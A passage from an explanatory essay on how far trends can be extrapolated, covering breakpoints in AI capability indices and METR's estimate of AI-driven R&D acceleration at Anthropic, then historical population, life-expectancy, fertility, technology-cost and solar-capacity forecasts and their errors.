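Only 17 models set a new record on the ECI in those four years, so the 5,000 dates give just a handful of distinct ways to divide the points. Epoch compared a bent line with a straight one by the Akaike criterion, and the bent line scored better by 5.2 points on the usual scale. It also scored better in 90 per cent of resampled datasets. The published scores imply that the straight line's total squared error was about 1.72 times the bent line's, which makes $F$ about $0.72 \times 14$, or 10. That would be strong evidence for a bend at a date fixed in advance. After a search, it modestly exceeds Andrews's critical value of 8.7, and Andrews did not design that table for 17 record scores on a rising trend. The bend is probably real, but the evidence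 for it is weaker than the chart suggests.

The date of the bend is much less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. In an informal exercise on an online forum, someone refitted METR's time horizons thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median date for the bend was April 2024, half a year earlier than Epoch's date for the same measure.

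That half year matters because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. If the trend bent in April, reasoning models would seem to have arrived too late to cause it. But both analyses model the change as a bend, and it may have been partly a jump.

Epoch AI's September 2026 update fits one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting non-reasoning models, instead of searching for a break date. The lines rise 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. A curve that can bend but not jump has to steepen before that day to reach the higher level. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning one in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. So a searched break date in spring 2024 is about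 what one would expect if reasoning models caused the speed-up in September 2024.

This doesn't prove that they did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and more computing used for each answer. Progress sped up on three of the report's four measures. It did not on the fourth, an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, though that index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

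The start date also affects these figures. Epoch's older analysis goes back to 2021 and puts the earlier rate at 8.3 points a year, while the update starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and puts it at 6. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it was released. It scored 126.2, and a year later the record was only 126.5. Starting the old trend at that peak makes it shallower, so the change to the new trend looks bigger.

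### Did AI speed up Anthropic?

In November 2026 the choice of dates became part of a dispute over whether AI was already speeding up its own development. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

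Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But they can see how much depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's public ECI scores are 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), a rise of about 22 points a year. The table compares that rate with three possible baselines, each calculated from just two models.

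| Baseline | Points a year | Speed-up since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 12.9 | 1.7 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 17.3 | 1.3 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February to September 2025) | 8.6 | 2.6 times |

Rates calculated from two scores are crude, since each score is uncertain by a point or two. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, is close to the first row and seems the fairest choice because it averages over both a fast stretch and a slow one. The choice of baseline matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much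 to the research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That conclusion could change depending on whether eight fast months in 2024–25 count as "sustained".

The break date matters even more when few models follow it. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, it estimated the speed-up on its index with the break at different releases. Growth was 1.86 times as fast after a break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 4.28 times as fast after a break at Claude Opus 4.6, ten weeks later. The later break left two months of data, dominated by one very strong model.

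One strong model might reflect a single jump rather than a new growth rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule that out. Adding recent internal models moved the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Forum user dprkay redrew the chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). Allowing both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope gave 1.63 times the old rate, and starting the new slope ten weeks later gave 1.69. dprkay suspects that the rate is now about double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times it for much of 2026, and says the whole pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

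### One speed-up per company

A different objection accepts the bend in Anthropic's trend but disputes its cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised it after METR's report came out, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. When the ECI is split by company, the 2024 speed-up comes from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company has doubled its rate once. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original pace, and it isn't. nostalgebraist asks why the Anthropic bend shouldn't be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

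The public frontier supports this reading. Epoch AI fits a single straight line to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026, and the last of them, Claude Fable 5, lies only half a point above it. By mid-August no newer model had beaten Fable 5, and the line had risen two points above its score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

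Two facts count against nostalgebraist's explanation. First, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, many months before Anthropic's trend bent, so the explanation must also assume that Anthropic took up reinforcement learning early but scaled it up late. That may have happened, but we can't tell from the public scores. Second, those scores leave out the unreleased models on which METR's higher estimate partly rests.

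The two sides are closer than they first appear. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and its 80 per cent refers to the speed-up as of October 2026. So they could both be right about late 2025 and still disagree about what has driven progress since. No holdout test on AECI can settle that, because both accounts fit the same scores. Other evidence could:

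- Anthropic's records would show when it increased the computing it spends on reinforcement learning. METR examined data of this kind, but outsiders can't.
- A late one-off gain predicts a straight line at the new, steeper rate. Help from AI that keeps improving predicts that the line will go on steepening.
- OpenAI had its speed-up in 2024, so it shouldn't have another if reinforcement learning is the whole story. If AI assistance matters, OpenAI's researchers have capable coding agents too, and its trend should bend again. A bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, would be especially strong evidence, since developers apply reinforcement learning only after pretraining.

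The second of these tests will take time, because steepening is a change in the rate of change, which is harder to detect in noisy scores than a single bend.

### Fixing the dates in advance

The advice to publish the results of every defensible analysis applies to cutoff dates too. METR partly followed it by giving a range of 1.1 to 2.9 beside its headline figure of 1.9. The range is uncomfortably wide, and a reader who saw only the headline figure would not know that.

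Analysts can also take their break dates from outside the series, as Epoch does when it splits reasoning from non-reasoning models. This avoids the penalty for searching, provided that nobody chose the event because the trend bent near it. That condition is hard to meet because model releases are so frequent. Epoch lists eleven models that Anthropic released between August 2025 and July 2026, and no day in that period is more than about five weeks from one of them, so almost any break date would have a release nearby that could be used to explain it. An event makes a good break date if someone predicted beforehand that it would change the trend, or if it also changed other trends that the analyst hadn't yet looked at.

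The surest remedy is still a real-time forecast. Epoch's September 2026 update extrapolates its trend line to a best ECI score of 169.9 at the end of the year, with a 90 per cent interval of 166.2 to 176.3. If the public frontier had doubled its pace from June 2026, it would reach about 178 by then, outside the interval. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would reach about 173, well inside it. A doubling could therefore be detected within months, but detecting a speed-up of the size that METR found across all companies would take longer.

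## What do population forecasts show?

Demographers have fitted curves to population counts for more than a century, so many of their forecasts have come due. They also know exactly what makes a population change. Over any period,

$$\text{new population} = \text{old population} + \text{births} - \text{deaths} + \text{net migration},$$

so when a forecast fails, anyone can look up which of the three flows caused the error.

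### A curve that held for forty years

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University published a formula for the population of the United States:

$$y = \frac{197.27}{1 + 67.32\,e^{-0.0313x}}.$$

Here $y$ is the population in millions and $x$ is the number of years since 1780. This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 197 million, and it assumes that the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already filled. The curve gives growth of 3.1 per cent a year in a nearly empty country and 1.7 per cent in 1910, when the population was 47 per cent of the ceiling.

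Pearl and Reed used the thirteen censuses from 1790 to 1910. Their curve passes exactly through three of the counts, one for each of its constants, and comes within about a million of the rest. They did the calculation in 1919, before the 1920 census results existed, so it was a real-time forecast. It was also bold because all of the curve's flattening lay beyond the data, with its steepest point in 1914.

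In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) checked their logistic curve against the next three censuses and listed its values for later years. The table compares those values with the counts in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*. The last column gives the error of a simple alternative forecast that adds 16 million people every decade, the increase between 1900 and 1910.

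| Census | Curve (millions) | Count (millions) | Error of curve | Error of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% | +2.1% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% | +0.9% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +3.5% | +6.3% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.8% | +3.0% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11.2% | −4.2% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17.4% | −7.6% |

(From 1950 the counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which add about half a per cent.)

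In 1950, a statistician had good reason to be impressed by the first four rows. Pearl and Reed had made four forecasts, up to forty years ahead, and none was off by more than 3.5 per cent. The statistician could also rule out steady percentage growth, because growth at the 1900s rate of 21 per cent per decade would have overshot the 1940 count by 24 per cent.

The ceiling was another matter. The rival has no ceiling, and its average error over those four censuses was 3.1 per cent, against 1.8 for the curve. The test therefore did little to separate a population nearing its limit from one that would go on growing by the same number of people each decade. The estimate of the ceiling was also unstable. In 1940 Pearl and colleagues refitted the curve to all sixteen censuses and got a ceiling of 184 million instead of 197. Both curves fitted the sixteen counts with a typical error of around a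 million, and they declined to say which would forecast better. (The old one did. The new one was 5 per cent too low in 1950.)

The growth figures were a plainer warning. The curve implied that the population would grow by 13.9 million in the 1930s and 12.4 million in the 1940s, but it actually grew by 8.9 million and then about 19 million. The 1950 forecast looked good because these two errors mostly cancelled out. The British statistician Udny Yule had supplied the relevant test in a 1925 address, partly reprinted in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997). Percentage growth falls continuously on a logistic curve, so a population whose percentage growth is steadily rising can't be following one. US growth roughly doubled between the 1930s and the 1940s, but Yule made an exception for passing disturbances, and in 1950 it was reasonable to attribute the swing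 to the Depression and the war.

With the baby boom, the population grew by 28 million in the 1950s, while the curve had predicted 10.6 million. The population passed the curve's supposed ceiling before 1970. Even Laplace's rule, with the trend's age counted from 1790, would have given the curve an 89 per cent chance of lasting from 1950 to 1970. A logistic curve fitted to the censuses from 1790 to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million.

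Pearl and Reed said that their curve would hold only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth, and that they would fit a new one if there was. But those conditions changed without a cataclysm when couples married younger and had more children.

### Life expectancy and its ceilings

*Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracked the highest national life expectancy for women in each year from 1840 to 2000. This record rose in a nearly straight line by about three months a year, repeatedly passing limits that experts had proposed. In 1928, for example, the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a ceiling of just under 65 years, which women in New Zealand had already exceeded.

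Anyone who held out the last twenty or forty years of this series would have found that the straight line beat the experts. But the evidence since then is mixed. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* (Hum, Verguet and colleagues, 2015) estimated that gains across 166 countries slowed from 5.9 months a year to 4.0 between 1950 and 2010. That alone doesn't contradict Oeppen and Vaupel, because countries that are catching up gain faster than the leader, and their gains must slow as they approach it. Jacques Vallin and France Meslé objected more directly in 2009, describing the record itself as a series of segments with different slopes.

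*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) makes the strongest case for a slowdown. It uses cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in a given year, whereas Oeppen and Vaupel used period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if they faced one year's death rates all their lives. The highest cohort life expectancy among 23 rich countries rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

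Most people born after 1938 are still alive, so Andrade and colleagues had to forecast the rest of their lives. All six methods they used gave 37 to 52 per cent slower gains in life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000. No birth year reaches an average lifespan of 100 under any of the methods.

An obvious objection is that forecasting methods of this kind have often been too pessimistic. Andrade and colleagues backtested them on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are nearly complete. The widely used Lee-Carter method missed by an average of 2.37 years, mostly by forecasting lives that were too short. For people born from 1939 to 1958, its forecast differs from the straight line by 3.01 years, so an error of the same size could explain 79 per cent of the apparent slowdown. For a newer method that smooths death rates, the figure is only 13 per cent. The forecast evidence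 for a slowdown therefore depends a good deal on which method one trusts.

A breakdown of the gains by age strengthens the case. The table shows the years of life expectancy added from one birth year to the next in Switzerland, which often holds the record for life expectancy. The last column shows the gains if future death rates fall twice as fast as forecast.

| Deaths prevented at ages | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 | Born 1939–2000, faster progress |
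|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

More than half of the slowdown comes from mortality under age 5, and 70 per cent from mortality under 20. These deaths are recorded rather than forecast, because every birth cohort in the study has already passed 20. Rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent. To restore the old pace, lower mortality after 60 would have to add about 0.4 years of life expectancy per birth year, more than four times the forecast gain from that age group.

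Extending the old line now requires a new source of progress, because the gains among children have already ended. Medicine might provide one. Andrade and colleagues allow for breakthroughs, and the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2025), where Andrade works, describes such forecasts as educated estimates. Dublin also had reasons for his ceiling, but he had to guess how far death rates could fall, while the loss of gains among children has already been observed.

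### How much of the past to fit

The Lee-Carter method is itself a good subject for a holdout test, because demographers have run so many. Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter introduced it in 1992. It describes the death rate $m$ at age $x$ in year $t$ as

$$\ln m_{x,t} = a_x + b_x k_t + \varepsilon_{x,t},$$

where $a_x$ is the average for that age, $k_t$ is a single index of mortality for the whole population, $b_x$ is how strongly each age responds to the index, and $\varepsilon_{x,t}$ is noise. To forecast, the analyst extends $k_t$ in a straight line at its average yearly change and leaves $b_x$ fixed.

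In *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting* (2006), Booth, Hyndman and colleagues applied the Lee-Carter method to men and women in ten countries, using data up to 1985, and scored the forecasts on 1986–2000. They tried three fitting periods. The first began in 1900 or 1921, the second in 1950, and the third between 1962 and 1976, with the start date chosen so that the index fell steadily throughout that period. The table gives average errors for the original method, which adjusts the index to match total deaths, and for a version without that adjustment.

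| Fitting period starts | Death rates at each age, original (typical factor) | Life expectancy, original (years) | Life expectancy, no adjustment (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 or 1921 | 1.47 | 0.78 | 1.81 |
| 1950 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 1962–1976 | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The shortest history gave the best forecasts because the pattern of progress had changed during the century. Early gains came largely from lower death rates among the young. A method fitted to the whole century extrapolates that pattern, so its forecast death rates are too low for the young and slightly too high for the old. These errors partly cancel in life expectancy, which is why the original method forecast life expectancy slightly better with the longest period than with the 1950 start, although its death-rate forecasts were much worse. Booth and colleagues say that small differences in life-expectancy accuracy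 are largely luck.

They also tried all 24 combinations of fitting period, adjustment and starting level, and the average error in life expectancy ranged from 0.48 to 1.81 years. The short fitting period's advantage may not hold further ahead, since they scored only fifteen years of forecasts.

Duerst, Schöley and Bohk-Ewald (2023), in *A Validation Workflow for Mortality Forecasting*, also moved the cutoff. They fitted the method to 30 years of data, forecast the next 20, and repeated this through the available history of 24 countries. Forecasts that started between 1980 and 1997 were mostly accurate, but many that started between the late nineteenth century and about 1960 were not. The errors were larger when the trend changed more between the fitted years and the forecast years. Forecasts were too low when progress sped up and too high when it slowed. They recommend the method for countries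 where mortality is changing smoothly. This is sensible, but a forecaster can't apply the advice in advance because their measure of smoothness includes the years being forecast.

### Birth rates that kept falling

The United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off or recover, but in many countries they kept falling. This error is the opposite of extending a trend for too long.

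Fertility is usually measured by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Without net migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The UN's 1980 projections assumed that countries below this level would return to it. By 1990, the UN assumed that low-fertility countries would have a rate of 1.9 in 2020–25, or 1.6 in its low variant. The actual rates in Italy, Spain and Japan were all below 1.35 in those years. The 2000 projections lowered the assumed rate again, to 1.7 for the countries with the lowest rates, and moved the date to 2045–50.

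The UN based these targets on a theory. Demographers had seen country after country move from high birth and death rates to low ones, and many expected births and deaths to end up roughly in balance. Birth rates did fall as expected, but there was little evidence about what would happen afterwards, because few countries had got that far. A 2024 study in *The Lancet*, *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, finds no sign of the rebound that some theorists predicted. It forecasts a fertility rate of 0.82 for South Korea in 2050, compared with 1.17 in the UN's 2022 projections, which would mean 30 per cent fewer births in each generation.

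Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares UN projections since 2010 with what followed in the six countries where fertility fell by the largest fraction between 2010 and 2019. The projections were too high, but any forecaster's projections would look too high in countries chosen for having the largest declines. Checking all countries, or the world as a whole, would be a fairer test.

The UN has forecast world population well. According to Our World in Data, most of its past projections were within 1 to 2 per cent of the latest estimates, and none was more than 5 per cent out. The 1968 edition forecast 4.46 billion people for 1980, and the figure was 4.44 billion. But the National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found that every past projection it examined for the 2000 population was too high, which would be unlikely if the method were unbiased. It also explains that the errors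 were small because most people alive on a given date are still alive three or four decades later, so a forecaster can get births badly wrong and still be close on the total. In Europe and North America, forecasters expected too many births and too many deaths among the old, so they overestimated the number of children and underestimated the number of pensioners, and the two errors offset each other in the total.

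Since the 2010 edition of its population projections, the UN has used a statistical method that estimates how fertility falls by combining the histories of all countries. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) points out that the older projections gave no statement of uncertainty. The new method produces thousands of possible futures for each country, from which the UN publishes a middle path and a range. *A sensitivity analysis of the projected median fertility trajectories* (Pelletier, 2021) warns that most users look only at the middle path, which sometimes shifts between editions even though the underlying data have hardly changed.

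Researchers can test a forecast's range as well as its central projection. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) fits an extended version of the method to fertility from 1950 to 2005 and scores it on 2005–2015. To imitate a real forecast, it takes its reference values for past fertility from the UN's 2008 edition, which lacks later corrections. If the ranges are right, 80 per cent of countries should fall inside their 80 per cent range. The existing method's ranges were somewhat too narrow, while the extended version's ranges contained close to the intended share of countries.

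This is a much better test than Pearl and Reed could run, because it has outcomes from about 200 countries. Those outcomes aren't independent, since the same fashions, recessions and contraceptives reach many countries at once. If they were independent, the measured share would be accurate to about 3 percentage points. If they carry only as much information as ten independent countries, it is accurate to about 13 points. The test also ended in 2015, so it doesn't cover the fall in South Korea's fertility rate from 1.24 that year to 0.72 in 2023.

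Forecasts that fertility rates will level off come true eventually. Astral Codex Ten notes that the fall may have ended in South Korea in 2025, while rates in Colombia and Chile were still dropping. A forecaster who predicted levelling off in every edition since 2010 would have been right once.

### What the totals hid

In all these cases the causes were in the public record but not visible in the population total. A statistician who distrusted the logistic curve in 1950 could have used that year's figures for the United States, which were about 3.6 million births, 1.5 million deaths and roughly 250,000 immigrants admitted. Ten more years at those rates give a population of about 175 million in 1960, which is 2.5 per cent too low, compared with 11 per cent for the curve.

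But forecasting from births, deaths and migration helps only if the forecaster predicts them correctly. American demographers who worked with births and deaths in the 1940s expected the low birth rates of the Depression to return, so they also forecast far too few people. The UN has always built its projections from births, deaths and migration, but its assumptions about births still led to errors in its fertility forecasts.

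The flows are most useful for showing which part of a forecast is already settled. Nearly everyone who will give birth or die in the next fifteen years is alive now, so demographers have to guess only their birth and death rates. For training compute, the closest equivalent is the data centres already under construction, which determine the supply for a few years at most.

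## How far ahead have technology and computing trends held?

Demographers can split population growth into births, deaths and migration, but someone forecasting the price of aluminium or transistors often has only the price history. Analysts who extend a trend in AI progress usually have only its history too. The best evidence on how well such histories predict the future comes from backtests across dozens of technologies, which also show how quickly errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead.

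### Sixty-two cost histories

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws of progress using yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. Each series ran for 10 to 39 years without gaps. The best known of these laws are Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

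Each law was backtested on each technology using expanding-window validation, with forecast errors measured on a logarithmic scale. One law, which combined Moore's and Wright's, fitted past data well but was dropped from the comparison because its forecasts were so erratic. The other five performed about equally well, with Wright's law slightly ahead and Moore's close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

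The errors grew steadily with lead time. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one of the 62 series. Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades earlier that if cost falls as $e^{-at}$ and cumulative production $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then cost is proportional to $x^{-a/g}$, which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found the same near tie with a different forecasting method, and in most cases the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar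 size. Thousands of backtests therefore could not show whether costs fall because time passes or because factories produce more, since the laws' forecasts differ only when production stops growing exponentially.

### How fast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a simple extrapolation should be at any lead time. They treat the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

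$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with variance $s^2$. Shocks accumulate. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price, whereas a price that varied around a fixed trend line would tend to return to the line.

The forecaster averages the last $m$ yearly changes to get an estimate $\hat\mu$, and adds it $t$ times to the latest value. The true value after $t$ years is the latest value plus $t\mu$ plus $t$ new shocks. The error is therefore

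$$t(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_t).$$

The first part is the error in the estimated growth rate. An average of $m$ independent changes has variance $s^2/m$, and multiplying it by $t$ multiplies the variance by $t^2$, which gives $s^2t^2/m$. The second part is a sum of $t$ independent shocks, with variance $s^2t$. Past shocks determine the first part and future shocks the second, so the two are independent and their variances add:

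$$\text{error variance} = s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The table gives the typical error, the square root of this expression, in multiples of $s$.

| Past changes used | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.16 | 5.48 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 2.74 | 4.47 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 2.50 | 3.87 | 6.3 |

When a trend is estimated from ten past yearly changes, the typical forecast error at five years is 2.6 times the error at one year, and at ten years it is 4.3 times. If a curve missed by a quarter of a doubling in a one-year holdout test, and that miss was typical, its ten-year forecast would typically miss by about one doubling.

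A one-year holdout also mostly tests yearly noise, whereas the error in a ten-year forecast comes equally from noise and from the estimated growth rate. The error in the growth rate accounts for a share $t/(m+t)$ of the variance, which is 9 per cent at one year and 50 per cent at ten. Suppose the estimated rate is half a doubling a year too high and yearly growth varies by 0.75 doublings, as in the invented series from the first section. The error in the rate makes the one-year forecast too high by 0.5 doublings, which is less than the noise, but it makes the ten-year forecast too high by 5 doublings, a factor of 32.

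Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on real data from 53 technologies, chosen from an initial 66 because their costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They backtested it from every possible cutoff, using the previous five changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with lead time roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large, probably because shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. When they extended the formula to allow for this, it matched the errors at nearly every lead time with a single correlation setting for all technologies.

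Correlated shocks make short tests even less informative because they hardly affect a one-year forecast but add up over ten years. With the extended formula and ten past changes, the typical ten-year error is 5.7 times the one-year error instead of 4.3 times.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980 and was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The middle forecast for 2030 works out to about $0.15, and they estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that the price would be above its 2013 level. Without the correlation, the formula would give only 1.3 per cent.

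Sudden changes of trend do occur in these cost histories, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that they are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This gives an AI forecaster only limited reassurance. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which ones were improving, and a forecaster at the time would not have known which trends to leave out. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13 per cent a year. The 53 they kept are also mostly slow-improving, since 39 are chemicals or metals, which improved by a few per cent a year. The fastest, DNA sequencing, fell in cost by a little over half each year.

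### Jumps

A random walk with normally distributed shocks almost never produces a very large jump. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that cost shocks were more extreme than a normal distribution would produce, but jumps in records of technical performance do appear to be more extreme.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, examined 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record of 600 had been rising by 2 a year and reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

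By this measure, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight. Chess programs, particle accelerators and telecommunications bandwidth showed no jump of even ten years.

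AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. The size of some jumps also depends on which curve is fitted to the trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster than an exponential.

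The frequency of jumps depends on the unit used to measure a trend's length, as it did for Lindy's law. Large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years of trend and made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. Epoch AI's capability index had 17 record scores in four years. For a series like that, the chance of a large jump is 0.4 per cent based on the rate per year and 21 per cent based on the rate per data point.

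I put more weight on the first figure. Most of the huge jumps came in trends that had been nearly flat, where a century of progress was small. In a series that doubles every six months, even a ten-year jump would be a factor of about a million.

Sudden jumps matter for extrapolation mainly when the growth rate also changes afterwards. Airspeed records rose by 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 flight of 1956 and by 129 mph a year after it. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after that.

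### Solar power and the cautious experts

Distrust of a trend can also produce bad forecasts. According to DW, the 2010 edition of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* implied about 85 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity worldwide by 2017, but the actual figure was 315 GW higher. The same edition projected 294 GW for 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, and the world passed that level more than a decade early.

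Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error kept recurring. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. Carbon Brief's *Guest Post* reports that the environmental group Greenpeace also consistently underestimated solar growth.

The IEA replied that policy had driven the growth. In 2008, for example, China set a 2020 target of 1.8 GW, which it had raised to 105 GW by the end of 2016. This is a reasonable defence of any single projection, since the IEA was working out what existing policies implied. But governments kept strengthening their policies, and a forecaster who noticed that pattern could have projected it too.

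The table compares extrapolation with "flat" forecasts of world solar capacity. Capacity grew from about 1.4 GW in 2000 to 23 GW in 2009, or 36 per cent a year. The first extrapolation extends that rate to 2017, and the second extends the 2009–2017 growth rate to 2026. The flat forecast for 2017 is the IEA's, and the one for 2026 assumes that yearly installations stay at their 2017 level of 99 GW.

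| Forecast | Growth continues | Flat installations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2017 | 280 GW | 85 GW | 400 GW |
| 2017 to 2026 | 10,000 GW | 1,290 GW | about 3,400 GW |

Extrapolation was fairly accurate in the first period but much less so over the next nine years. In the first period it was 30 per cent too low, while the IEA's projection was too low by a factor of nearly 5, so an analyst in 2017 could fairly have concluded that the exponential was reliable and the experts' projections were not. Over the next nine years, the exponential was too high by a factor of 2.9 and the flat projection was too low by a factor of 2.6.

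The 2026 figure is a projection for the end of the year, but the slowdown is already visible. The IEA expects 547 GW of new solar in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025, which would be the first fall in over a decade (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026). The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it still expected in August (Joule Post, *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters*, 2026). Most of that cut comes from China, where a 2025 reform made solar producers sell power on the open market at much lower prices. Policy can therefore reduce solar installations as well as increase them, which supports the IEA's account of what drives solar growth.

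Enthusiasts for the trend have also made forecasts that look too high. In a pv magazine column, three researchers at LUT University criticised the IEA's record and said the world could be expected to install 1,000 GW of solar a year at some point between 2025 and 2030. The IEA now expects 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF 658 GW. The IEA's history of flat projections is a reason to doubt its figure, but this time BloombergNEF's forecast is similar and both can point to a cause.

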